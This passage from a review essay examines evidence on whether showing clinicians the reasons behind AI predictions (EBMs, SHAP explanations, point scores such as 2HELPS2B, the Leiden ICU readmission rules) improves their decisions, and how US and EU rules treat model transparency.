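Accuracy is a poor measure of performance on this task. Only 67 of the 205 patients went back on the ventilator, so someone who predicted that nobody would need it again would be right 67% of the time, more often than the unassisted clinicians. The clinicians scored lower because they were cautious, which is reasonable when a missed case can be an emergency. They caught 82.4% of the patients who needed the ventilator again without GITO, and 89.8% with it. Combined with the accuracy figures, these rates imply that false alarms fell from about 71 to about 48, which accounts for most of the improvement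 in accuracy.

GITO alone was right 75.6% of the time, so the clinicians would have been slightly more accurate if they had copied every prediction. They evidently did not, because GITO alone identified only 72% to 78% of the patients who needed the ventilator again, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. The clinicians seem to have combined the predictions with their own caution, and they might have done the same with a risk score shown without reasons.

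Clinicians corrected many of their own mistakes after seeing GITO's output. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the clinicians did not just accept it passively, but someone who accepted every prediction would also correct many mistakes, because the model was right more often than the clinicians were. Practice may also have contributed, since six of the nine participants worked without GITO first, so they were judging the same patients for the second time when they used it.

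The paper also describes nine clinicians in its methods but mentions three in its introduction, and it gives 67 out of 205 as 43% when it is 33%. The results need confirmation from a study with clearer reporting.

### Separating the prediction from the reasons

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, included the missing comparison. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid through a drip and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor worked through 16 cases, the first four as practice. In some cases the doctors saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw what other doctors had prescribed for similar patients, a dose recommended by an AI system, or that recommended dose with an explanation.

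Seeing the AI's recommended dose changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. Compared with prescriptions for the same patients without advice, fluid doses shifted by an average of 90 ml per hour with the AI dose alone and 85 ml per hour with both the dose and the explanation. The average shift in vasopressor dose was the same in both conditions. Seeing other doctors' prescriptions had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant.

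The explanation was weak, and a better one might have had more influence. The AI system sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a dose for each group. The explanation listed the five variables on which the patient was closest to the group's average. A doctor could see why the patient belonged to the group but not why that group should receive the recommended dose. Some doctors also said the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible.

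More influence would not necessarily mean better decisions, however. If good explanations led doctors to follow sound recommendations more closely and poor recommendations less closely, their decisions could improve without any change in the average shift. Nagendran and colleagues measured how far the advice moved doctors' decisions, but they could not check whether those decisions improved because there is no agreed correct dose for these patients.

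In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital cases, and the researchers measured how far each dose was from the one recommended by a panel of three specialists. The average difference was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 units when the clinicians saw the AI's dose, and 0.89 units when they also saw the reasons for it.

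On these figures, showing the reasons helped about as much as showing the dose. But neither step was statistically significant on its own, although the difference between no AI and the full system was. Everyone also went through the conditions in the same order, with the same cases and at least a week between rounds, so some of the improvement in the last round could come from practice.

The AI was a black-box neural network, and the explanation came from a post-hoc method related to SHAP that can also attribute a prediction to pairs of variables. He and colleagues adjusted this method to agree with medical knowledge. One patient had received less insulin before lunch and had higher blood sugar afterwards. In the original explanation, this combination counted towards lowering the next dose, which makes no medical sense. After the adjustment, it counted towards raising the dose.

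The adjustment changed the explanation but not the model that calculated the dose, so it would have hidden this mistake if the model had really made it. With an EBM, a developer who wanted a more sensible bar would have to change the model itself, which would also change the prediction. Specialists judged 74% of the items in the adjusted explanations entirely correct, compared with 53% before, but these figures measure agreement with medical knowledge rather than with the model.

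Neither experiment rules out a modest benefit from explanations. If doctors were 70% accurate with predictions alone and 73% accurate with explanations added, researchers would need about 3,500 independent decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study that compares each doctor's decisions with and without explanations can need fewer, but eight clinicians are still too few to represent doctors in general.

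### What the five studies can show

| Task | Model type | Explanation | Comparison | Result | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG patterns | Partly readable network | Similar recordings | No AI; full system | 47% and 71% correct | The full system helps non-experts |
| Death in kidney failure | Black box | Attention weights and written advice | No AI; full system | 62.5% and 72.5% correct | Very little about accuracy, with 40 judgements each way |
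| Return to the ventilator | Black box | Post-hoc contributions and written text | No AI; full system | 59.5% and 73.2% correct | The full system probably helps, but not why |
| Sepsis treatment | Black box | Five variables typical of the patient's group | No AI; other doctors' doses; AI dose; AI dose with reasons | Fluid shifted by 90 ml/h with the AI dose, 85 ml/h with reasons | This explanation added no measurable influence |
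| Insulin doses | Black box | Post-hoc contributions adjusted to medical knowledge | No AI; AI dose; AI dose with reasons | Average error of 1.14, 1.01 and 0.89 units | Reasons may help, but practice could explain it |

None of these studies tested an EBM, so none shows how an EBM's transparency alone affects clinicians' decisions. They also didn't measure patients' outcomes. Averaging the results would not isolate the effect of showing the reasons, because the large gains come from comparisons with no AI, and those gains include the benefit of the predictions.

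The two studies that separate the effect of showing reasons from the effect of showing predictions used post-hoc or partial explanations of black-box models. An EBM's bars would describe the model's calculation more faithfully, but this would affect decisions only if doctors noticed the difference and acted on it. The bars could therefore help more or less than the explanations in these experiments did.

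### Experience

Less experienced clinicians probably gain more from a good system, since they have more room to improve. In the insulin study, clinicians with one to three years of experience became significantly more accurate with the full system, while those with at least four years changed little. The large gain in the EEG study was also among non-experts. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, cited by Nagendran and colleagues, explanations made non-specialist doctors more accurate at reading chest X-rays but did not help specialists.

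In the AICare study, by contrast, accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among the five senior staff and fell from 73% to 60% among the three junior staff, though neither change was statistically significant. The paper defines juniors as people with up to five years of experience, but its participant list shows only one such person among the eight. These results are too weak to conclude that AICare harms juniors.

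In the sepsis study, doctors with more years of experience were not clearly more or less likely to follow the AI's dose. This is consistent with the other results, because a junior and a senior doctor can follow the same advice equally closely, but the junior will benefit more if the junior's first choice was further from the best one.

### Time

In the sepsis study, adding an explanation to the AI's recommended dose did not significantly increase the time doctors spent on a case. They averaged 79 seconds with the dose alone, 83 seconds with the dose and explanation, and 83 seconds with no advice. This is the most useful of the available timing comparisons because it separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. However, the explanation was short, and some doctors may have ignored it.

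Studies comparing work with and without AI found mixed effects on speed. In the EEG study, people averaged 32 seconds per recording with the model and 25 without it. With AICare, the overall time was about the same. Senior staff took 132 seconds with the system and 114 without it, while juniors took 75 with it and 111 without it, but neither difference was statistically significant. Screen recordings showed that seniors inspected individual points on the risk curve more often, perhaps because they were checking the model while juniors used it as a starting point.

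Time fell most with GITO, from 206 minutes to 53 for all 205 patients, or from about a minute per patient to 15 seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the explanations directed clinicians to the most important variables. But participants may also have been faster because they simply read the risk score and agreed with it, or because most of them had seen the patients before. If clinicians save time by checking less, a hospital needs to know how often they miss a wrong prediction.

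### Simulated cases and real care

In all five studies, clinicians judged past cases on a screen. This lets researchers give everyone the same information, but it leaves out much of what makes real decisions difficult. A doctor in intensive care can examine the patient, try a dose and see how the patient responds an hour later. The doctor may also be looking after several other patients and never open the explanation, whereas participants in the GITO study had to review the system's output before answering.

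*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a more realistic experiment, a physical simulation in which doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressor before seeing an AI system's recommendation. They then changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%). Their first choices also varied widely, although they had the same information about each patient. This variation makes a small effect of explanations harder to detect, and a change of dose doesn't show that the new dose is better.

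The cases in an experiment can also differ from those on a ward. The EEG study used roughly equal numbers of six categories, but one of them, "everything else", made up 60% of recordings in a later sample from another hospital. A system that helps people tell the five harmful patterns apart may be less useful when most recordings show none of them, and false alarms may matter more.

Even if decisions improve, patients may not benefit. In the insulin study, adding the reasons brought doses closer to the panel's by an average of 0.12 units, which may have no noticeable effect on blood sugar. Correctly predicting that a patient will need the ventilator again helps only if the doctor can act on it, such as by waiting longer before taking the patient off, and the delay has its own risks. To measure the effect on patients, researchers would have to follow them after their doctors had used the system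 in real care.

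## Do visible reasons help clinicians notice when the model is wrong?

One argument for showing doctors a model's reasons is that a bad reason can alert them that the prediction may be wrong. For example, if the screen shows that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's predicted risk of death, the doctor should distrust the prediction, but would not know to do so from the predicted risk alone.

To test this, researchers have to include wrong advice in their experiments. They also have to measure separately how often people follow the advice when it is right and when it is wrong, because overall accuracy can rise even if people catch fewer errors.

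### Better accuracy with fewer errors caught

Suppose doctors make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions with a model that is right in 80% of cases. When they see only its predictions, they follow right advice 70% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time. When they also see its reasons, these figures rise to 80% and 50%. There are only two options, so a doctor who rejects wrong advice makes the right decision. The last two columns of the table show the results of the same behaviour if the model were right in only 40% of cases.

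| Decisions out of 1,000 | Model right in 80%, no reasons | Model right in 80%, with reasons | Model right in 40%, no reasons | Model right in 40%, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 560 | 640 | 280 | 320 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 120 | 100 | 360 | 300 |
| Correct decisions | 680 (68%) | 740 (74%) | 640 (64%) | 620 (62%) |

With the better model, accuracy rises from 68% to 74%, although the doctors catch 20 fewer errors. Accuracy rises because they follow the model more often and it is usually right. They are no better at telling good advice from bad, since in both conditions they follow right advice 30 percentage points more often than wrong advice.

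With the worse model, the same change lowers accuracy from 64% to 62%. A model that is right in 80% of cases overall can still be this inaccurate for one group, such as patients whose treatment has changed since the hospital collected the training data. In general, reasons raise accuracy if a × r is greater than (1 − a) × w, where a is the proportion of cases in which the model is right, and r and w are the increases in how often doctors follow right and wrong advice. Here r and w are both 10 points, so reasons raise accuracy only if the model is right more than half the time.

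The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. With the better model, showing reasons prevents 80 mistakes and causes 20. If the 20 were missed emergencies and the 80 were unnecessary nights in hospital, patients could be worse off despite the higher accuracy.

### A transparent model of apartment prices

The closest test of a true glass-box model used members of the public. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments at Microsoft Research in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw the same model as a black box. The model used either eight variables or only two, floor area and number of bathrooms.

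The first experiment split 1,250 participants into four groups with a model and one without, each with about 250 people. Each person judged twelve apartments, and the last two were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this estimate less than people who saw a black box (p = 0.003).

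A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result (p < 0.001). The test statistics imply a fairly small effect, about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. The researchers invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but people without a model also gave lower estimates for it. For the other unusual apartment, a real one with two bathrooms, seeing the weights made people's estimates less accurate but did not bring them significantly closer to the model's estimate.

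People who saw the weights of the two-variable model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-variable black box. Most people would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. People who saw all eight weights were worse than the other groups at guessing the model's predictions and less accurate in their own price estimates for ordinary apartments.

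### Biased diagnoses and unsuitable drugs

Clinicians also have trouble rejecting wrong advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Two cases had no AI prediction, to provide a baseline. In other cases, the clinicians saw predictions from either a standard black-box model or a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations as well.

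Jabbour and colleagues found that biased predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from the baseline. Showing explanations with those predictions raised accuracy by 2.3 points, about a fifth of the loss, but this improvement was not statistically significant. Accuracy was 4.4 points above the baseline when clinicians saw the standard model's predictions with explanations, but this gain includes the effect of the predictions themselves.

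In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice, eight with a good recommendation and four with a poor one. The researchers wrote the recommendations but presented them as the output of machine-learning models. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as the best choice (1), fair (0.5) or the worst (0). Without advice, the clinicians' choices averaged 0.357.

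| What the clinicians saw | Score after good advice | Score after poor advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| With an empty explanation ("based on patients' ICD-9 codes") | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| With four features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| With relevant prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored lowest, at 0.262, when a poor recommendation came with four features of the patient's history, a display much like a short list of a model's contributions. This was significantly below their score without advice, but not significantly below the 0.298 they scored with a poor recommendation alone. Listing the features clearly didn't protect clinicians from bad advice, but the study can't establish that it did extra harm. The data therefore support a weaker conclusion than the one Jacobs and colleagues draw, that explanations can make over-reliance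 worse.

The clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. They would have scored 1 on the cases with good recommendations if they had accepted them all, but they averaged 0.384. Across all cases, the recommendations alone would have scored 0.667, while the clinicians who saw them scored 0.356, almost exactly the same as without advice. They had some reason to be wary, because the experiment presented each recommendation as coming from a different model, so they could not learn how reliable any one model was.

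### Evidence in favour of explanations

Explanations may be more useful for persuading people to accept good advice than for helping them notice bad advice. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 people in ten countries to look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each person judged the scans in three sessions, in random order, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with its prediction and annotations on the scan. The study has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists and that the advice was wrong in 20% of cases.

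Ignoring correct advice lowered performance more than following wrong advice did, partly because correct advice was four times as common. Annotations made participants less likely to ignore correct advice and improved their performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

According to Yesil, correct AI advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). With that advice, someone who would be right 80% of the time unaided would be right 88% of the time. This increase includes the effect of the prediction as well as the annotations. The reported benefit of the annotations is that people accepted more correct advice, which is different from catching errors.

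*Calibrating Reliance* likewise found that ignoring good advice was more common and did more harm than following bad advice. It tested more than 300 medical professionals on six kinds of diagnosis, including knee scans and heart tracings. They made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, which raised their average accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

The most direct evidence that reasons help clinicians catch errors comes from Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*. They tested CORONET, a black-box model that advises whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. Twenty-three UK health professionals judged five invented patients with only CORONET's recommendation and score, then five others with SHAP bars and a plot comparing the patient with previous ones. Each set included one patient whom CORONET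 wrongly recommended sending home.

Eight of the 23 participants (35%) overruled the wrong recommendation when they saw only the score, and 12 (52%) did so when they also saw the explanation. This would fit the idea that explanations expose errors, but the difference is four people, and the two wrong recommendations concerned different patients. The patient in the first set had kidney problems caused by the rapid breakdown of a tumour after chemotherapy. The patient in the second set had also recently had chemotherapy, and participants may have found her need for admission easier to recognise. Everyone saw the cases in the same order, so practice could also have helped.

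Wysocki and colleagues also report that explanations help in ambiguous cases, based on participants' own ratings of how much the tool helped when they were unsure. These ratings rose for 52% of participants and fell for 22%, and the overall change narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). After seeing the explanations, 57% reported no change in how well they understood why the model made wrong recommendations, and 17% reported that they understood less.

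### Why people miss errors

Too much information can distract people from the case itself. In their fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some participants a message pointing out unusual apartments. Among those who saw it, people with the transparent model corrected the model's mistake about as well as people with the black box. Without the message, people had probably been studying the weights and overlooked the strange combination of one bedroom and three bathrooms.

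Detail can also make wrong advice more convincing. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors on skin conditions. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model made members of the public more confident even when the AI was wrong, and that people often found vague explanations more convincing. The doctors were less swayed by wrong advice, and did best when shown the prediction without an explanation. In the antidepressant study, however, the empty explanation did not make poor recommendations more persuasive, so an explanation may need some content to be convincing.

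Bergomi and colleagues use the term "white box paradox" for persuasive explanations that create unwarranted trust. The clinicians in their COVID-19 study agreed with 86% of the predictions, so they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. This figure may exaggerate the problem, because predictions counted as wrong if they differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and some may have been reasonable. Each clinician also saw all the right predictions first, which may have increased their trust.

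A third possibility is that people use explanations to confirm what they already believe. With explanations, participants in the CORONET study took a median of 38 seconds when they agreed with the tool and 84 seconds when they overruled it. Without explanations, they took 48 and 61 seconds. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that explanations reassure people who already agree and make the others think harder. But the cases with explanations always came last, when participants were more practised or perhaps bored. At least 12 of the slow decisions were also about the one patient whom CORONET wrongly recommended sending home.

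If confirmation is the problem, asking doctors to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's advice might help. HospiMedica reports that people in the dermatology study relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own opinion. In the third apartment experiment, people gave their own estimates before they saw the model. Those with the transparent model corrected its mistakes better than those who had it in the first two experiments. But the third experiment also had a shorter training phase and put the unusual apartments in random positions, so the early estimates may not explain the whole improvement.

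Finally, the displayed reasons may not reveal the error. CORONET was built to assess the severity of a patient's COVID-19 and did not account for cancer emergencies. Its SHAP bars could therefore look sensible for a patient who needed admission because of chemotherapy, and a clinician had to know what the bars left out to notice the error.

Even when all the relevant variables are in the model, right and wrong predictions can have much the same reasons. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends that developers compare the main contributors to right and wrong predictions, and warns that these may overlap. If age and breathing rate contribute most to both, a doctor can't use them to tell which predictions to reject.

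### What would be different with an EBM

The apartment results probably carry over to EBMs better than the other results do, because both models add up contributions that people can read. The apartment model made its mistake on the combination of extra bathrooms and a single bedroom. Its weight for bathrooms looked reasonable, since extra bathrooms usually do raise the price. An EBM without a term for that pair of variables would make a similar mistake, and none of its bars would look wrong. But doctors know far more about patients than most people know about apartment prices, and bars for one patient may be easier to read than a list of weights.

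Clinicians would probably respond to an EBM's bars much as they did to CORONET's SHAP bars, because the two displays look alike. The EBM's bars would show each input's exact contribution to the prediction, but this would not have helped clinicians notice the planted errors, which came from information the model did not consider.

The results from biased image models are less likely to carry over to EBMs. If an image model predicted pneumonia too often in old people, its explanation might highlight part of the lung, which would give no hint that age was the problem. An EBM's explanation would include a bar for age, and a doctor might notice that it was unusually long. No one has planted such a fault in an EBM and asked clinicians to find it, so it is unknown whether they would notice often enough to make a difference.

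Some faults would be easy to miss even in an exact display. For example, the asthma term in the pneumonia model contributes only about −0.22 in log-odds. A very sick patient would probably have several other findings with larger contributions, so a screen that showed only the five longest bars could leave asthma out.

Careful review before a model is used also leaves fewer faults for doctors to find at the bedside. If reviewers have already removed the asthma term, a larger share of the remaining errors will come from unrecorded facts or unusual combinations of ordinary findings. Other apparent errors will be due to chance, because some patients with a correctly estimated low risk will still die, and the bars cannot show which ones.

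For unusual patients, a warning might work better than more bars, as it did in the apartment experiment. InterpretML's histograms each cover only one variable, so they would not have shown that the apartment was strange if one bedroom and three bathrooms were each common in the data. A useful warning would have to be based on how rare the combination is.

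## Are glass-box models used in routine care, and does the law require them?

Doctors and nurses use simple glass-box models every day, in the form of point scores. As of October 2026, however, there appears to be no published report of an EBM in routine clinical care or in a prospective trial with patients. US and EU rules mostly require information about a model, rather than requiring that the model be a glass box.

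### Published models and working tools

Researchers have tested most published models only on old records. The next step is a silent trial, in which the software makes predictions for current patients but staff don't see them. This shows whether the live data arrive as expected and whether the predictions come true. Researchers can measure any effect on care only when clinicians see the predictions.

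Recent EBM papers mostly stop at the first step, testing the model on patients whose care is already over. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* tests an EBM that predicts which emergency patients will be admitted. *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery* trains one on patients from 2014 to 2021 and tests it on patients from 2022 and 2023. Both papers test on later patients, which is harder than a random split because equipment and clinical habits change.

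Other EBMs are much further from routine care. The one in *Explainable Boosting Machine in Sepsis Prediction Using Platelet Metabolomics* had an AUC of 0.864, but the data came from only 39 people and the uncertainty range was 0.736 to 1.000. The paper warns that such a model is not ready for clinical use. The Münster readmission model, the screen for Aboriginal mothers and the GAM Changer sepsis model have no published results from routine care either.

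Some hospitals do use black-box models. Mahyoub, Yadav and colleagues report that Virtua Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, put an XGBoost sepsis model into its electronic record system, with Shapley values to explain the model's output. A model therefore doesn't have to be readable to be adopted, and being readable isn't enough to get it adopted.

### A point score learned by a machine

Most point scores come from experts or from simplified regressions. Nurses in British hospitals, for example, add up points for breathing rate, blood pressure and a few other signs to decide how urgently a patient needs a doctor. An algorithm can also learn a score directly from data. In 2017, Aaron Struck, Berk Ustun, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues published 2HELPS2B, a six-item score that estimates a hospital patient's risk of having a seizure during EEG monitoring. Their algorithm searched for the small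 set of whole-number points that best fitted several thousand recordings.

| Part of the name | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | A repeating pattern faster than 2 hertz (twice a second) | 1 |
| E | Isolated epileptic spikes | 1 |
| L | Certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or on both sides independently | 1 |
| P | "Plus" features, such as fast activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
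| S | An earlier seizure | 1 |
| 2B | Brief bursts of rhythmic activity that may be the start of a seizure | 2 |

The total minus 3 gives the log-odds, so the risk is 1/(1 + e^(3 − total)). A patient with no points has a risk of just under 5%. A patient with an earlier seizure and isolated spikes has 2 points and a risk of 27%. If the EEG also shows the brief bursts, the total rises to 4 and the risk to 73%. A doctor can memorise the whole model, and a hospital can start using it without connecting any software.

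*Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* reports that several studies have validated the 2HELPS2B score in patients with critical illness or brain injury. It tests the score on short routine EEGs because many hospitals can't offer continuous monitoring. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*, from 2026, examines whether the score is also related to recovery and death in hospital, and notes that risk scores based on the first EEG may help doctors decide how long to monitor. Both papers treat 2HELPS2B as an established clinical tool, but neither counts the hospitals that use it or establishes that patients do better because of it.

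Better targeting of EEGs might save staff time without reducing deaths. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a Swiss trial in which 364 patients had either continuous EEG or two 20-minute recordings. Continuous EEG found more abnormal activity, but mortality after six months was similar. Using the score also requires someone who can read an EEG. Its arithmetic is transparent, but five of its six items are expert judgements. In the EEG dataset of Barnett and colleagues, two experts often disagreed about what a recording showed.

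### The Leiden rules

A more recent glass-box model, from Leiden University and its hospital in the Netherlands, estimates the risk that a patient who leaves intensive care will return within seven days. Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups*, trained it on admissions from 2011 to early 2020. Of the 12,172 admissions they included, 6.7% were followed by a readmission. The model consists of five rules and a default risk for patients who match none of them.

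| Group | Conditions | Readmitted | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest urea at least 12.1, and median breathing rate at least 23.5 in the last 24 hours | 22.3% | 494 |
| 2 | Longest clotting time at least 43.1, and average urea at least 16.3 | 19.9% | 548 |
| 3 | Average white-cell count at least 20.81 in the last 24 hours | 16.2% | 464 |
| 4 | At least six potassium tests in the first 24 hours, and not admitted after heart or chest surgery | 13.1% | 1,979 |
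| 5 | At least two platelet tests in the first 24 hours, last urea below 9.2, and admitted after heart or chest surgery | 1.9% | 3,922 |
| None | No rule applies | 5.9% | 3,220 |

The Leiden rules have no order, unlike those in an ordinary rule list, so a doctor can read each one on its own. If a patient fits two rules, the model pools everyone who fits either rule and uses the proportion of them who were readmitted.

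Pooling can lower a patient's estimated risk when they have a second warning sign. Suppose 60 patients fit both rule 1 and rule 3, and 12 of them returned (both numbers are invented). The pool then contains 898 patients, of whom about 173 returned, so a patient who fits both rules would get an estimate of 19.3%, lower than a patient who fits only rule 1. The training method favours rules whose overlapping groups have similar risks, which should keep such errors small.

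The rules had an AUC of 0.705, compared with 0.752 for XGBoost on the same patients, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. A conventional decision tree had an AUC of 0.686 with 27 rules. Yang and colleagues tested the model at only one hospital and did not study it with users, a step they call necessary before deployment.

Skipr, a Dutch healthcare news site, went beyond the paper in its report on the white-cell group. It said that patients whose white-cell count clearly rises in the last 24 hours return more than three times as often. The paper's rule uses the average count over those hours, so a patient whose count is high but falling can also fit it. The group's risk was 16.2%, about 2.4 times the overall rate. A ratio above three would fit group 1, whose risk was 22.3%. The paper's finding is still plausible and useful, since a high count can be a sign of infection, and a doctor who sees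 it might order more tests before discharge.

LUMC's explainable AI model for intensive care was not in use, according to Skipr and Leiden Bio Science Park's *LUMC develops explainable AI to help decide when ICU patients are ready*. Leiden University's *Doctors need an AI model they can understand* (2026) could give the impression that it was, because it states that the model "is proving to work" and gives intensive-care doctors a risk assessment they can follow.

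### What a readable model still needs

The first obstacle is connecting the model to the hospital's record system. Yang and colleagues took their data from two hospital systems and turned them into 550 variables. The finished rules need fewer than ten, so they would be much easier to connect than the Münster model with its 67 curves. But software would still have to calculate values such as a 24-hour median before each discharge, and handle missing results the same way as in training.

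The model also has to work at the hospital that wants to use it. Rules 4 and 5 count tests, so they partly reflect how often Leiden's staff order them. If another hospital routinely measured potassium six times on the first day, nearly all its patients without heart or chest surgery would fall into group 4. A doctor could see this risk by reading the rule, but would need local data to find the right threshold.

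HealthITAnalytics' *Retraining Improves Performance of ICU Predictive Analytics Model* describes a test in Leiden of Pacmed Critical, another tool for the same discharge decision. Pacmed Critical is an EU-certified machine-learning tool that its developers built on records from Amsterdam, where its AUC was 0.78. Researchers tested it on 10,052 Leiden admissions and found that it performed better after retraining on local data. The study is also a chapter of de Hond (2023), *From code to clinic*. If a model needs retraining after moving between two Dutch university hospitals, hospitals need to test models locally even when they are certified or have a readable formula.

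After that, someone has to keep monitoring the model. Rule 2 depends on the same type of clotting test that the Münster hospital changed in 2019. A similar change in Leiden could suddenly move patients into or out of group 2 without any change in their health. If doctors keep high-risk patients longer because of the model and fewer of them return, its risk estimates will start to look too high. Retraining it on the new records could then lead it to rate these patients as low-risk. This is the same as the asthma problem, except that using the model caused the extra care.

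Finally, the result has to lead to an action. If Leiden kept everyone in group 3 for an extra day, it would use 464 bed days, about 389 of them for patients who would not have returned anyway. A longer stay also increases the risk of infection. The paper does not identify which patients in the group would benefit from an intervention, or which intervention would help them.

*AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism* (Walsh, Long and colleagues, 2025) is a protocol for a trial of an alert that recommends treatment to prevent blood clots. The alert appears only for patients who may be at high risk, are not already receiving active treatment and have no medical reason to avoid it. The trial will measure whether fewer patients develop clots. An EBM would need a plan this specific just as much as a black-box model would.

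### What the rules require

The table lists the main US and EU requirements. The last column is an interpretation of the rules, and the EU interpretation is tentative.

| Rule | What it requires | Who gets it | Can a documented black box comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption from device regulation | The basis of each recommendation, including inputs, methods and test results | The health professional | Yes, if the professional can review the basis |
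| US certification of record systems, before the 2026 changes | Facts about a predictive tool's purpose, data and performance | Users of the record system | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Transparent operation and instructions for use | The hospital | Probably |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Means to oversee, override and stop the system | The staff who oversee it | Probably |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The affected person, on request | Probably |

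### US device regulation

A 2016 US law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a health professional's judgement instead of replacing it. The professional must also be able to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software. People cite this fourth criterion in favour of glass-box models.

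The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in its January 2026 guidance how developers can meet this criterion. It recommends that they describe the inputs, general method, data and validation results in plain language. The software should also show relevant patient information, including any missing values. The FDA lists machine learning among the possible methods and recommends the same disclosure "regardless of the complexity of the software", but it accepts other approaches that achieve the same purpose. The guidance is not legally binding, but it indicates which products the agency intends to regulate.

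In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails the fourth criterion because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, the details of the datasets, or the key variables behind each recommendation. The FDA does not object to the algorithm itself. An EBM would also fail if its developer withheld the same information, and a black-box model might pass with full documentation and a good account of the key variables. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public FDA briefing, an official said that large language models, which are far harder to interpret than boosted trees, "may meet" the criterion if they sufficiently enable independent review.

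A fully readable model can still count as a device. The FDA reasons that people in a hurry over-rely on automated advice and have no time to review its basis, so it treats software for time-critical decisions, such as sepsis alarms, as a device however transparent it is. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth in 2026 but still has not defined "time-critical". The Leiden model might fail the first criterion, because its first rule uses a day's worth of breathing rates and the FDA may treat repeated measurements from a monitor as a signal pattern.

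Software that fails a criterion counts as a device. It is still allowed, but its developer has to follow the rules for devices, which do not require a readable model. Software that gives a single risk score, where one score is clinically appropriate, fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if it meets the other three.

The fourth criterion is based on the assumption that professionals will rely less on the software if they can review the reasons for its recommendations. The experiments with planted errors give that assumption little support. The FDA acknowledges that developers may need to test whether users can review those reasons, but it has no specific recommendations for such tests.

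### US rules for record systems

A second set of US rules covers electronic record systems that developers want the government to certify. Since the start of 2025, these developers have had to supply an AI "model card" for predictive tools that come with the system, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. The card includes details such as the tool's purpose, training data and performance. Hospitals can use the cards to compare products, but a card does not have to include the tool's formula, and tools that hospitals build themselves do not need a card.

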